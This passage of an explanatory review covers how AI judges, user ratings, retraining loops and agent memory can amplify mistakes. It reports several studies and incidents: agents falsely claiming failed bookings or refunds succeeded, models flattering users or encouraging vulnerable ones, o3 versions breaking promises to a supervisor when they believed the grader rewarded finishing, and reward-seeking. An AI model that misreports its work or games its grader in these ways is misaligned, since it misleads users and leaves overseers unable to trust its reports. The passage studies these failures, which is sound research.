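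The clearest evidence that wording affects the judges comes from a small preliminary experiment in the same paper. Advani rewrote agents' admissions of failure in the style of a confident success report, leaving the task outcome unchanged. This changed the judges' verdicts in roughly 20–25% of cases. It had a similar effect on a simple word-based classifier Advani had trained to detect false claims, which otherwise did much better than the judges.

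### Order, length and style

A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever it reads first. Developers can randomise the order, which turns the bias into noise, or ask in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. If they always show the new version's answer first, the bias becomes part of the measured improvement.

Length and style are harder to control because they are part of the answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested both, along with other surface features. A developer can't simply remove length and style before grading, since a longer answer sometimes contains something the user needs. For agents, the number of actions may have a similar effect. Advani suggests that judges took long sequences of actions as a sign that the task was complete, even when the agent had only read data and changed nothing.

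### Preference for its own work

A judge may also rate its own output above better work. This matters most when an agent grades itself, because it can reject the better examples it should learn from. Even the strongest models need such examples. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in Epoch AI's next round of tests met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

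A model might favour its own work because something about it is familiar. It might also lack the skill needed both to produce better work and to recognise it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues similarly found that models struggled to judge answers to problems they couldn't fix.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tries to separate these explanations by comparing how a judge treats its own answers with how it treats answers from similarly capable models. On a set of maths problems, this comparison removed about 99% of the measured self-preference on average. On multiple-choice exam questions, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers. Poor judgement therefore explains much of the self-preference measured in earlier tests, but not all of it.

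The direction of the bias also varies. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) examined 20 models and found that 8 favoured their own output, 9 marked it down and 3 did neither to a significant degree. A developer therefore can't apply the same correction to every judge.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how a judge and outside judges ranked the same answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount, so replacing a judge with another model from the same family would not have helped. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found a family preference in most pairings of Qwen-based models that judge images and text.

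Hiding the authors' names didn't remove the judges' bias toward their own answers in the medical test, and revealing the names reduced it by about 8%. The bias also remained in seven of the eight judges when the rubric was removed. A judge can favour its own answer without recognising it. For example, if a model has learned incorrectly that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it will write this in its answer and later mark the statement as correct.

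### Learning from predicted success

Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, tested what happens when an agent trains on another model's verdicts. Their agent shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store where a program checks whether the purchase meets every requirement. One version of the agent trained in the store itself, and another trained in a world model, a language model that predicts the next page and, at the end, whether the purchase succeeded. That final prediction served as the reward.

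After 150 updates, the success rate on 200 test tasks was 63.5% for the agent trained in the store and 56.5% for the agent trained in the world model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards, because the world model can also show the agent wrong pages.

Mao and colleagues therefore continued training two copies of one partly trained agent, changing only the source of the rewards. Both copies saw simulated pages, which the world model now predicted from what had really happened in the store instead of from its own earlier predictions. After 30 more updates, the copy with checked rewards succeeded on 60.0% of the test tasks, and the copy with predicted rewards on 51.0%.

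The nine-point gap is about 1.8 standard errors for two samples of 200 tasks, before allowing for differences between training runs. A second comparison was less clear. The researchers started from an earlier version of the agent and supplied checked rewards for half of the tasks, leaving everything else simulated. This agent was ahead of the one trained purely in the world model at updates 90 and 120, but behind it at update 150 (54.0% against 56.5%). Checked rewards probably help, but we can't tell by how much from these tests.

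The evidence on how the errors grow is stronger. The researchers replayed the agent's actions in the store and counted false successes, which are purchases the world model marked as successful but that failed the real check. Between updates 30 and 75, these rose from 37 to 131 per 1,024 attempts, while the number of good purchases the world model rejected stayed between 8 and 12. A test of the world model at update 30 would therefore have greatly underestimated its false approvals at update 75.

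The effect of a wrong verdict on training depends on the other verdicts in its group. Mao and colleagues used GRPO with eight attempts at each task, so the agent learns nothing from a group if the world model wrongly marks all eight as successes. One false success alongside seven failures has a much larger effect, because the update makes the agent more likely to repeat that attempt and less likely to repeat the others.

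Mao and colleagues used this to decide which attempts to check when they were limited to a quarter of the groups. They chose the groups in which correcting the rewards was likely to change the relative scores most. This raised success to 61.0%, compared with 53.5% when they picked groups at random.

### When judges agree

Developers often check a judge by comparing its ratings with users' ratings, or they ask several judges and take a vote. Both methods work well if the errors are independent. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and fails 300. It confidently reports 120 of the failures as successes and admits the other 180. Two judges each approve 90% of the tasks completed correctly, and their errors on those tasks are independent. But both approve all 120 false reports and reject all 180 admitted failures.

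| | Tasks | Each judge approves | Both approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper work | 700 | 630 | 567 |
| Failures reported as successes | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Failures the agent admits | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 750 | 687 |

The judges agree on 87% of the tasks, but requiring both to approve does not make approvals more reliable. A single judge's approvals are correct 84% of the time, and joint approvals 83%, because the second judge rejects some of the correct work that the first approved but none of the false reports. If the two judges approved the same number of failures but made their errors independently, they would both approve only 48 of the 300 failures, and 92% of their joint approvals would be correct.

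Now suppose an update leads the agent to report another 60 of its failures as successes, and both judges approve these failures, which they used to reject. Each judge's approvals rise from 750 to 810, although the work hasn't changed. The false approval rate rises from 40% to 60%, but someone monitoring only the judges' agreement would miss this, because they still agree on 87% of tasks.

Real judges share errors. The top judges in OSReward had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.71 with each other, and a majority vote of the best three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best one alone. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of the runs, but this is a weak reason for optimism, because a pool with one judge that approves everything and another that rejects everything would reach 100%.

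Sun and colleagues spent about $100 to have Claude Opus 4.8 grade the 1,019 runs, or ten cents a verdict. At that rate, a million verdicts would cost $100,000, so they also used agreement between judges to label data for training cheaper ones. Several strong judges graded a large collection of runs, and the researchers kept the roughly 85% on which nearly all the judges agreed. This removes many ambiguous cases, but in the invented example it would keep all 120 false reports and label them as successes.

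Agreement between a judge and the users has the same weakness when both rely on the agent's account. The kettle buyer believes she has her refund, and a judge that reads only the conversation has no evidence that she is wrong. In OpenClaw-RL, the judge also reads the user's reaction, so some agreement is built into the method. The developer would learn more from checking the shop's payment records than from having a judge read the same conversation.

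### Training on controlled pairs

Causal approaches to reward models try to remove a bias during training. A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores it gives to two answers, a common formula for the probability that people prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Training adjusts the model's scores to fit the recorded preferences. If better answers also tend to be longer, the model can fit many of those preferences by giving longer answers higher scores.

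Training on controlled pairs of answers breaks this link. In one kind of pair, the answers differ only in an irrelevant feature, such as a more confident tone, and are labeled a tie. The target probability is then one half, which the formula gives only when the scores are equal, so the model learns to ignore that feature. In the other kind, the answers have the same tone and length but differ in quality, and the model has to score the better one higher, which keeps it from learning to ignore quality as well.

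For a support agent, a developer could take a run in which the refund failed and the agent said so, then rewrite only the last message to claim success. The two versions should get the same score for task success, though a developer who also wants honest reports should score the false one lower. To make a pair that differs in quality, the developer could keep the confident message and change whether the refund went through. The reward model can learn to tell these two runs apart only if its input includes the refund's status, because the inputs are otherwise identical.

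*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* generated extra training pairs to counter the surface features it had tested. This helped, but the models still disagreed with the majority of human raters on 32.5% of the test pairs, down from 39.4%. Their overall score on a general benchmark did not fall.

Sun and colleagues also trained judges to reject false successes, though not with controlled pairs of this kind. Their larger model was 85.6% accurate on the full set of runs and cost far less than the best commercial judges. It still approved about 40% of the failures in the hard set, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 4.8.

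To build controlled pairs, a developer has to name the irrelevant feature or use a generator that varies it. If a language model chooses the features, the pairs cover only those it happens to change. A rewrite can also alter more than intended. If it makes a message longer as well as more confident, the pair no longer isolates tone. The agent also keeps changing after the developer has built the pairs, so a reward model trained to ignore a confident tone may still approve an agent that has learned to paste an invented payment receipt into its reply.

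## How does retraining turn a small bias into a large one?

A single update can teach an agent a bad habit, but repeated updates can do more damage because each version of the agent produces the data that the next one learns from. When users approve a mistake, the next version makes it more often, and users approve it again. The mistake can come to dominate the agent's behavior even if the bias in the ratings never grows.

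### Ten rounds of updates

Suppose an agent has two ways of doing a task. With method A, it works carefully and reports any problems. With method B, it takes shortcuts and reports that everything went well. A succeeds 60% of the time and B 40%. Users approve 90% of the real successes with either method. They approve only 10% of A's failures, which the agent admits, but 70% of B's. The formula for the visible approval rate, s·t + (1 − s)·f, gives

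A: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%

B: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 78%

At first the agent uses B for 10% of its tasks, and the developer trains each new version to imitate the approved attempts of the last one. Out of 1,000 tasks, users approve 522 of the 900 done with A and 78 of the 100 done with B. B therefore makes up 78 of the 600 approved attempts, or 13%, and the next version uses it for 13% of tasks. Each round multiplies the odds of B by 78/58, or about 1.34, so after n rounds

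odds of B = (1/9) × (78/58)ⁿ.

| Rounds | Use of B | Approval | Success | Failures among approved attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 60% | 58% | 13% |
| 5 | 33% | 65% | 53% | 26% |
| 10 | 68% | 72% | 46% | 42% |
| 20 | 98% | 78% | 40% | 53% |

The change is hard to notice in the early rounds. After two rounds, the agent uses B for 17% of tasks and its success rate has fallen by only 1.3 points. B spreads fastest when the two methods are about equally common, and its share then grows by about seven points a round. The training data also get worse, because more than half of B's approved attempts are failures.

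The same loop would remove B if the developer could train on real successes. Each round would then multiply B's odds by 40/60, and its share would drop below 1% in six rounds.

### What would stop the loop

In the model, each version copies the approved mix exactly, users' habits and both success rates stay fixed, and all tasks are alike. In practice, developers usually add data from other sources, which can slow the change or reverse it.

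Users can stop the loop if they catch more of B's failures. Once they approve fewer than about 37% of them, B earns fewer approvals than A and starts to disappear. Just above that level, B still spreads, but slowly. The developer can also check approved attempts at random and discard the failures, but B keeps growing until the checks cover about 53% of approved attempts. A developer can also notice the spreading behaviour and change the reward, as Cursor did with Composer's needless questions.

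Another brake is to penalise the model for moving away from a fixed starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what a reward does under such a penalty. In the ideal case, training makes the probability of a reply y proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(β·r(y)),

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the training. Take any trait, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. Training multiplies the odds of that trait by the average of e^(β·r) over replies that have it, divided by the average over replies that don't.

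The choice of starting model therefore matters a great deal. If the starting model and the reward stay the same, further rounds have the same target and the factor applies only once. If each new version becomes the next starting model, the factor applies every round, as in the table.

Shapira and colleagues also show that a trait can spread even when replies with it earn less on average, because strong training favours the highest scores. Suppose half of a model's replies are honest and score 2. The other half flatter the user, and 90% of these score 1 while 10% score 3. The average is 2 for honesty and 1.2 for flattery. If a developer samples two replies at a time and keeps the better one, flattery falls from 50% of replies to 30% of those kept. With 16 samples, the share kept is 56%, and with 64 it is 96%. A developer who tried only mild selection would conclude that the reward discouraged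 flattery.

The paper proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level. As with controlled pairs, the developer has to specify the bias in advance.

### Training on a model's own outputs

Training on a model's outputs doesn't by itself amplify a bias. If the developer in the example trained the model on all its attempts instead of only the approved ones, B would stay at 10%. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* with traits such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. They gave a model one of these traits, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the outputs of the model with the trait. They then trained another fresh copy on that copy's outputs, and so on.

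The traits mostly persisted or faded. Only 12 of the 270 runs in which the models wrote documents amplified a trait, and small changes in the amount of data could make a growing trait fade instead. When a trait did grow, the writing usually became incoherent. For example, one superstitiously optimistic model ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

Roe and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model towards one reply and away from another, and always preferred the latest version's reply to the original model's. The traits now grew reliably if each round continued from the last version's weights, but mostly did not if each round restarted from the original model.

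Restarting is therefore a plausible defence, but this experiment had no users, and the newer reply won regardless of its content. If a developer restarts and then trains the model to imitate the latest version's user-approved attempts, B still carries over through the data.

### A booking agent learns to lie

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) was an early test of the whole loop. In each round, a model talked to simulated users, who rated its replies. Training then moved the model towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones, and the new version produced the data for the next round. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already gone through safety training and behaved well in nearly all cases.

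In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool calls and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. In other cases it acted as though it had never tried to book anything.

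In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whose profiles suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else sound advice.

The sound ratings from the other 98% of users didn't prevent this, because the model could distinguish the two groups. In the odds model, each group has its own approval rates and therefore its own feedback loop. The problem is also hard to see in averages, because an agent that misbehaves with every vulnerable user and nobody else does so in only 2% of conversations. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original.

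One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety data into each round of training. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour fell little, though the model did better on the standard tests. A developer could easily have taken the better test results as proof that the problem was gone.

The other remedy was to have a second language model discard harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, the filter kept the model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was a subtler way to avoid a bad rating. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline ones.

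The experiment shows what a retraining loop can do when users reward manipulation, but not how common such users are. Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' instructions, and they concede that one setting, in which users enjoyed the results of harmful advice, was unrealistic. The booking result depends less on unusual users, since real customers often can't see a failed tool call either. Similar behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

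### Hearts from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, large test with real users of Meta's chatbot, who can mark a message with a heart and did so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users actually gave hearts, so it predicted that rate very well.

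They then trained three versions of the chatbot, changing only the weight of this reward relative to separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

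People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely to have one. The chatbot learned from this to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

Han and colleagues describe only one round of collecting reactions, so they didn't measure whether the habit would grow. But if Meta had collected its next data from the strongest version, "bye" would have had nearly four times as many chances to receive hearts. The drop in helpfulness was measured by a reward model's scores, not by checking whether users got what they needed.

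Training models on what an audience prefers can also favour false claims. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, and trained them on the versions that simulated audiences preferred. In 18 of 20 comparisons, the trained models produced more of some kind of harmful content, such as misrepresentation or disinformation, than the untrained models.

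The size of the change varied widely. Misrepresentation in one model's sales pitches rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%, while disinformation in the other's social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The two exceptions both involved the first model's social media posts, which became more accurate. Real people preferred the trained model's sales pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so some of what the model had learned from simulated customers also worked on humans.

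### Correct ratings can spread a bias too

A bias can spread even when every rating is correct, unlike in the example with methods A and B, where users make mistakes. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately trained a model so that its better replies to certain prompts tended to contain the word "AI". They sampled several replies to each prompt, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a reward model on the rankings.

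When GPT-4.1 compared two replies with similar content, it ranked the one without the word "AI" higher 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. This happened because only the winning reply contained the word in 41% of the training pairs, while only the losing reply contained it in about one pair in 800. Further training raised the share of replies containing "AI" from 19.4% to nearly 100%.

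The same thing happened when selection favored replies that promoted a brand, a political view or the model's own survival. Even reward models from elsewhere, without this bias, selected biased replies more often, because the good replies in this model's output were the biased ones. When Hahm and colleagues made biased and unbiased replies equally good, the bias did not grow.

Quality and bias are unlikely to be so closely linked in an ordinary model, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works but gives little evidence of how often it occurs. It also suggests that more careful raters would not solve the problem. Existing remedies, including retraining the reward model as the chatbot changes, didn't remove the bias without making the replies worse.

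### Learning from the wrong customers

Kongsilp's experiment followed the loop for longer than the others did. A very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, shopped in the simulated store WebShop by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the judge had access to the true result, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work using the customer's words, its score peaked at 52 after about six days, fell back to its starting level of 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

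In another experiment, a separate model judged from the customers' reactions which attempts to accept. Two of the five runs did well. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after a single night in which the judge mistook polite thanks for approval and accepted one to three failed attempts in each run. Nearly all the attempts those three runs learned from afterwards were also failures, because the agents had mostly stopped buying anything and so had few successes to learn from.

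Across 97 runs of 14 days each, the share of failures among the accepted attempts correlated at −0.81 with the final score. Part of this correlation arises because a worse agent produces more failures for the judge to accept. The runs that collapsed after the first night are better evidence that training on accepted failures came before the decline. A few examples probably matter much less in a large product, where each update draws on thousands of conversations.

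Keeping failures out was not enough either. With a stricter judge, four out of five runs stayed between 53 and 60 for the first two weeks but dropped to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Their lessons were still mostly correct, but there were few of them. The odds model does not cover this kind of decline, which comes from having too little good data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

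OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, a different use of memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The company's own test sets gave generally good results, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the metrics and the testers' impressions, and it followed the metrics and released the update.

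There is little reason to doubt OpenAI's account of its own decisions, but its explanation of what made the model sycophantic is less certain. OpenAI calls the explanation an "early assessment" and says that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post reports a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs reward, so it's unclear how much of the change that reward caused. OpenAI also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

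The explanation is plausible because a small change in weights can reverse which reply training favours. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply three points above the honest one. If the thumbs reward has 10% of the total weight, the honest reply scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points higher overall. At 30%, the flattering reply scores 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points higher. The two replies tie at 25%. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

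The A/B test couldn't resolve the question because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are much the same reactions that the new reward was based on. The incident shows that the kind of update that starts the loop can pass a company's usual release checks. It doesn't show a bias growing over many rounds, because it involved a single update that OpenAI withdrew within days.

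OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including unreliability and hallucination, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process.

### Goblins

The other OpenAI incident was harmless. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI noticed the increase while looking into complaints that the model was too familiar, and did not find it alarming.

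Mentions of goblins became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced many of them to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had instructions to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

During training, OpenAI used a special reward to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without those words. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions as in samples with them.

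OpenAI concludes that the habit of mentioning goblins spread from the Nerdy personality to the rest of the model, and describes a loop that could have contributed. The reward favours a playful style, and some playful outputs mention goblins. The model then produces more outputs like these, and some become examples for later fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mention goblins and gremlins, as well as unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

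The measurements show that the reward favoured creature words, that the habit of using them grew with and without the Nerdy instructions, and that they were in the later training data. They don't show how much each step of the loop contributed, because OpenAI reports no test in which it trained a model with the reward but without the reused outputs, or the reverse. The results of Roe and colleagues suggest that reused outputs pass a habit on to the next model and the reward strengthens it.

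There is other evidence that a habit can spread beyond the task that rewarded it. Liang and colleagues trained chatbots only on immediate ratings from a simulated shop, and the chatbots then did worse than the original models on general tests of truthfulness.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, telling the model not to mention them.

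The reward in this case came from OpenAI's own training design, not from users' ratings. An error in user feedback could spread through reused outputs in the same way. It would be harder to find if it consisted of plausible false claims, because they are harder to search for in a dataset than the word "goblin".

### Models that work out what the grader rewards

In all these cases, the agent does not need to know that anyone is grading it. A model might instead learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The grader is whatever scores the model, such as a reward model or a set of tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this strategy reward-seeking. OpenAI collaborated on the study with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and similar risks.

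Reward hacking can occur without reward-seeking, and vice versa. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about rewards, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it predicts that good behaviour will score best. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model aiming to satisfy the grader and one aiming to do the job properly act alike whenever the grader rewards proper work.

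To separate them, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader by training two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. Putting such a claim in the prompt works less well, because models often recognise it as a test.

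Each copy then got a coding task that required a restricted tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often the copies broke their promise, for an early and a late stage in the training of OpenAI's o3 model.

| Stage of training | Copy that believed the grader rewards finishing | Copy that believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
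| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. It became honest when it believed that honesty would score well. In simpler tests of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, the model also sided with the grader over users and developers more often as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between tests.

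To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to reward-hack, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that a version of Kimi K2.5 with a weaker tendency to reward-hack shifted far less.

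The versions of o3 tested came from a training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training, so these results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The tests covered only coding and a few honesty tasks. The invented documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs about its grader. For instance, both sets made the early version break fewer promises, probably because the documents mentioned honesty so often.

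Højmark and colleagues did not study ratings from users either. If a deployed agent treated its users as graders, the odds model would underestimate how quickly it could change. Method B needed ten rounds to take over because each version could only build on what the last one had done. A reward-seeking agent could switch to B as soon as it believed users would approve, and back again whenever it thought someone was checking.

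## How do agents reinforce mistakes without retraining?

An agent can also repeat and strengthen a mistake through its memory, without any change to its weights. One customer's thanks can be enough to create a misleading memory entry, which can change what the agent does on its next task.

### How a false lesson takes hold

Suppose the shop's agent from the kettle case now issues refunds through a web page that reloads whether or not the payment succeeds. The agent clicks "Refund", sees the page reload and tells the customer the refund went through. The payment has failed, but the customer types "ok thanks". The memory system treats her reply as a sign of success and has a language model write down what worked: "The refund went through when the page reloads."

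A week later, another customer asks for a refund. The system puts the few memory entries most similar to the request into the agent's prompt. The agent used to open the payment record after each refund to check it. Now it clicks to issue the refund, sees the page reload and tells the customer the refund went through. If one in five of these refunds fails, nearly every customer still thanks the agent, and the system saves each of these conversations to the memory as another success.

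*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a simulation in which a customer service agent granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then came to link refunds with high ratings. The paper also illustrates an agent that offers refunds nobody has asked for. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested 11 models with a growing memory in sales, service, medicine and finance, and found that unsafe behaviour rose sharply once the memory was switched on.

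A lesson can be false even if the outcome behind it was correct. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a memory system of that name, gives an example from WebArena. The task was to list the repositories with more than 100 stars that a user had contributed to. There were none, so the right answer was "N/A". An early version of the system stored a lesson to answer "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved this lesson and answered "N/A" although suitable repositories existed, and it failed all 24 attempts.

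A later version stored a different lesson, to sort the projects by stars and check the counts. The agent then succeeded in all 24 attempts. Between the two versions, Song and colleagues had stopped drawing lessons from lucky successes and had hidden the answer key from the model that writes the lessons. It's unclear which change helped.

Lucky successes were fairly common. Of 7,937 attempts that WebArena's checker accepted, an automated judge flagged 412 (about 5%) as right for the wrong reasons. In 345 of these, the agent gave no final answer, and in many of those cases the checker accepted the blank as a match for "N/A". Two people reviewed a sample and confirmed 91.5% of the flagged cases in it.

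### Copying past work

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that the more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. They call this experience-following. It is useful when the stored output was right, but when it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error. If the new output is then stored in memory, the error can carry over to later tasks.

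They tested three agents: one that writes code to query health records, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies attacks on a network. Each agent used GPT-4o-mini, started with 100 to 180 examples and then worked through more than a thousand tasks. The table shows how often each agent succeeded under four rules for adding to its memory.

| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
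|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The third row is closest to a deployed agent that stores unverified successes. Its method nearly doubled the success rate on health records. In driving, the agent did worse than if it had stored nothing new, even though the language model had rejected almost half of its attempts.

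Xiong and colleagues tested whether errors in memory caused the loss by rerunning the driving tasks with the same retrieved cases but with correct paths in place of the agent's stored ones. Performance improved immediately. The gap between the two versions then widened as the agent added more of its work to memory, both when it stored everything and when a language model chose what to store. This is good evidence that stored errors spread, because only the stored paths differed.

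Agents seem to rely much less on lessons than on full records of past tasks. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tampered with the memories of four systems. Success usually fell sharply when they emptied the records or swapped them for unrelated ones, but it usually changed little when they garbled the lessons or replaced them with symbols such as "%$#&". In a system that stored only lessons, removing them lowered success, but replacing them with meaningless symbols hardly did.

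Based on this evidence, the refund lesson might do little harm on its own, and the stored conversations in which the agent skipped the check would be more dangerous. But an agent can ignore a garbled lesson more easily than a false one that makes sense and fits the task. Zhao and colleagues also found that many of the lessons were too vague to guide anyone. The lesson in Song and colleagues' example, "Answer N/A", was specific, and the agent followed it every time.

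### Lessons that return after deletion

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) argue in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that the refund lesson can come back after a developer deletes it. The memory still holds the conversations in which the agent clicked "Refund", saw the page reload and received thanks. The next time a language model draws lessons from these conversations, it can find the same pattern and write the same lesson again without seeing the old one. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction.

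They break it into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the records behind a new lesson include a task the agent did with a faulty lesson in its prompt. Let α be the chance that the new lesson is then faulty as well, and η the chance that the system stores it. The chance that a faulty lesson enters the memory in this way is

q · α · η.

With invented values of 50%, 40% and 90%, this chance is 18% each time the system writes a lesson. If the values stayed the same and each lesson were independent, the chance of at least one such lesson in five would be 1 − 0.82⁵, or 63%. Deleting the old lesson keeps it out of new tasks, but q falls only slowly because the old records remain. Excluding those records from lesson-writing would reduce q to zero immediately.

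Automatic clean-up might not delete the refund lesson in the first place. One system in the comparison regularly removed the lowest-scoring fifth of its well-used lessons, with a score of roughly

(successes / uses) × ln(1 + uses).

Suppose the agent has used the refund lesson 100 times and customers have thanked it 98 times. The lesson scores 0.98 × 4.62 = 4.5. A sound lesson, which tells the agent to check the payment record first, has been used 20 times and earned 17 thanks, because three customers were annoyed to hear of a delay. It scores 0.85 × 3.04 = 2.6, so it is more likely to be removed.

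Wang and colleagues propose a design they call anti-persistence, in which the agent keeps records of past tasks and their outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, the agent either gives the model the relevant records unchanged or has the model turn them into one of three kinds of temporary guidance: actions to copy, an overall plan, or mistakes to avoid. The agent discards the guidance after the task. It chooses among these four options by their results on similar tasks, with a small penalty for the extra model call that guidance requires and a bonus for options it has rarely tried.

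They compared memory designs on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (a set of simulated school science tasks). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted tasks it had not trained on. The table shows final success rates averaged over three models.

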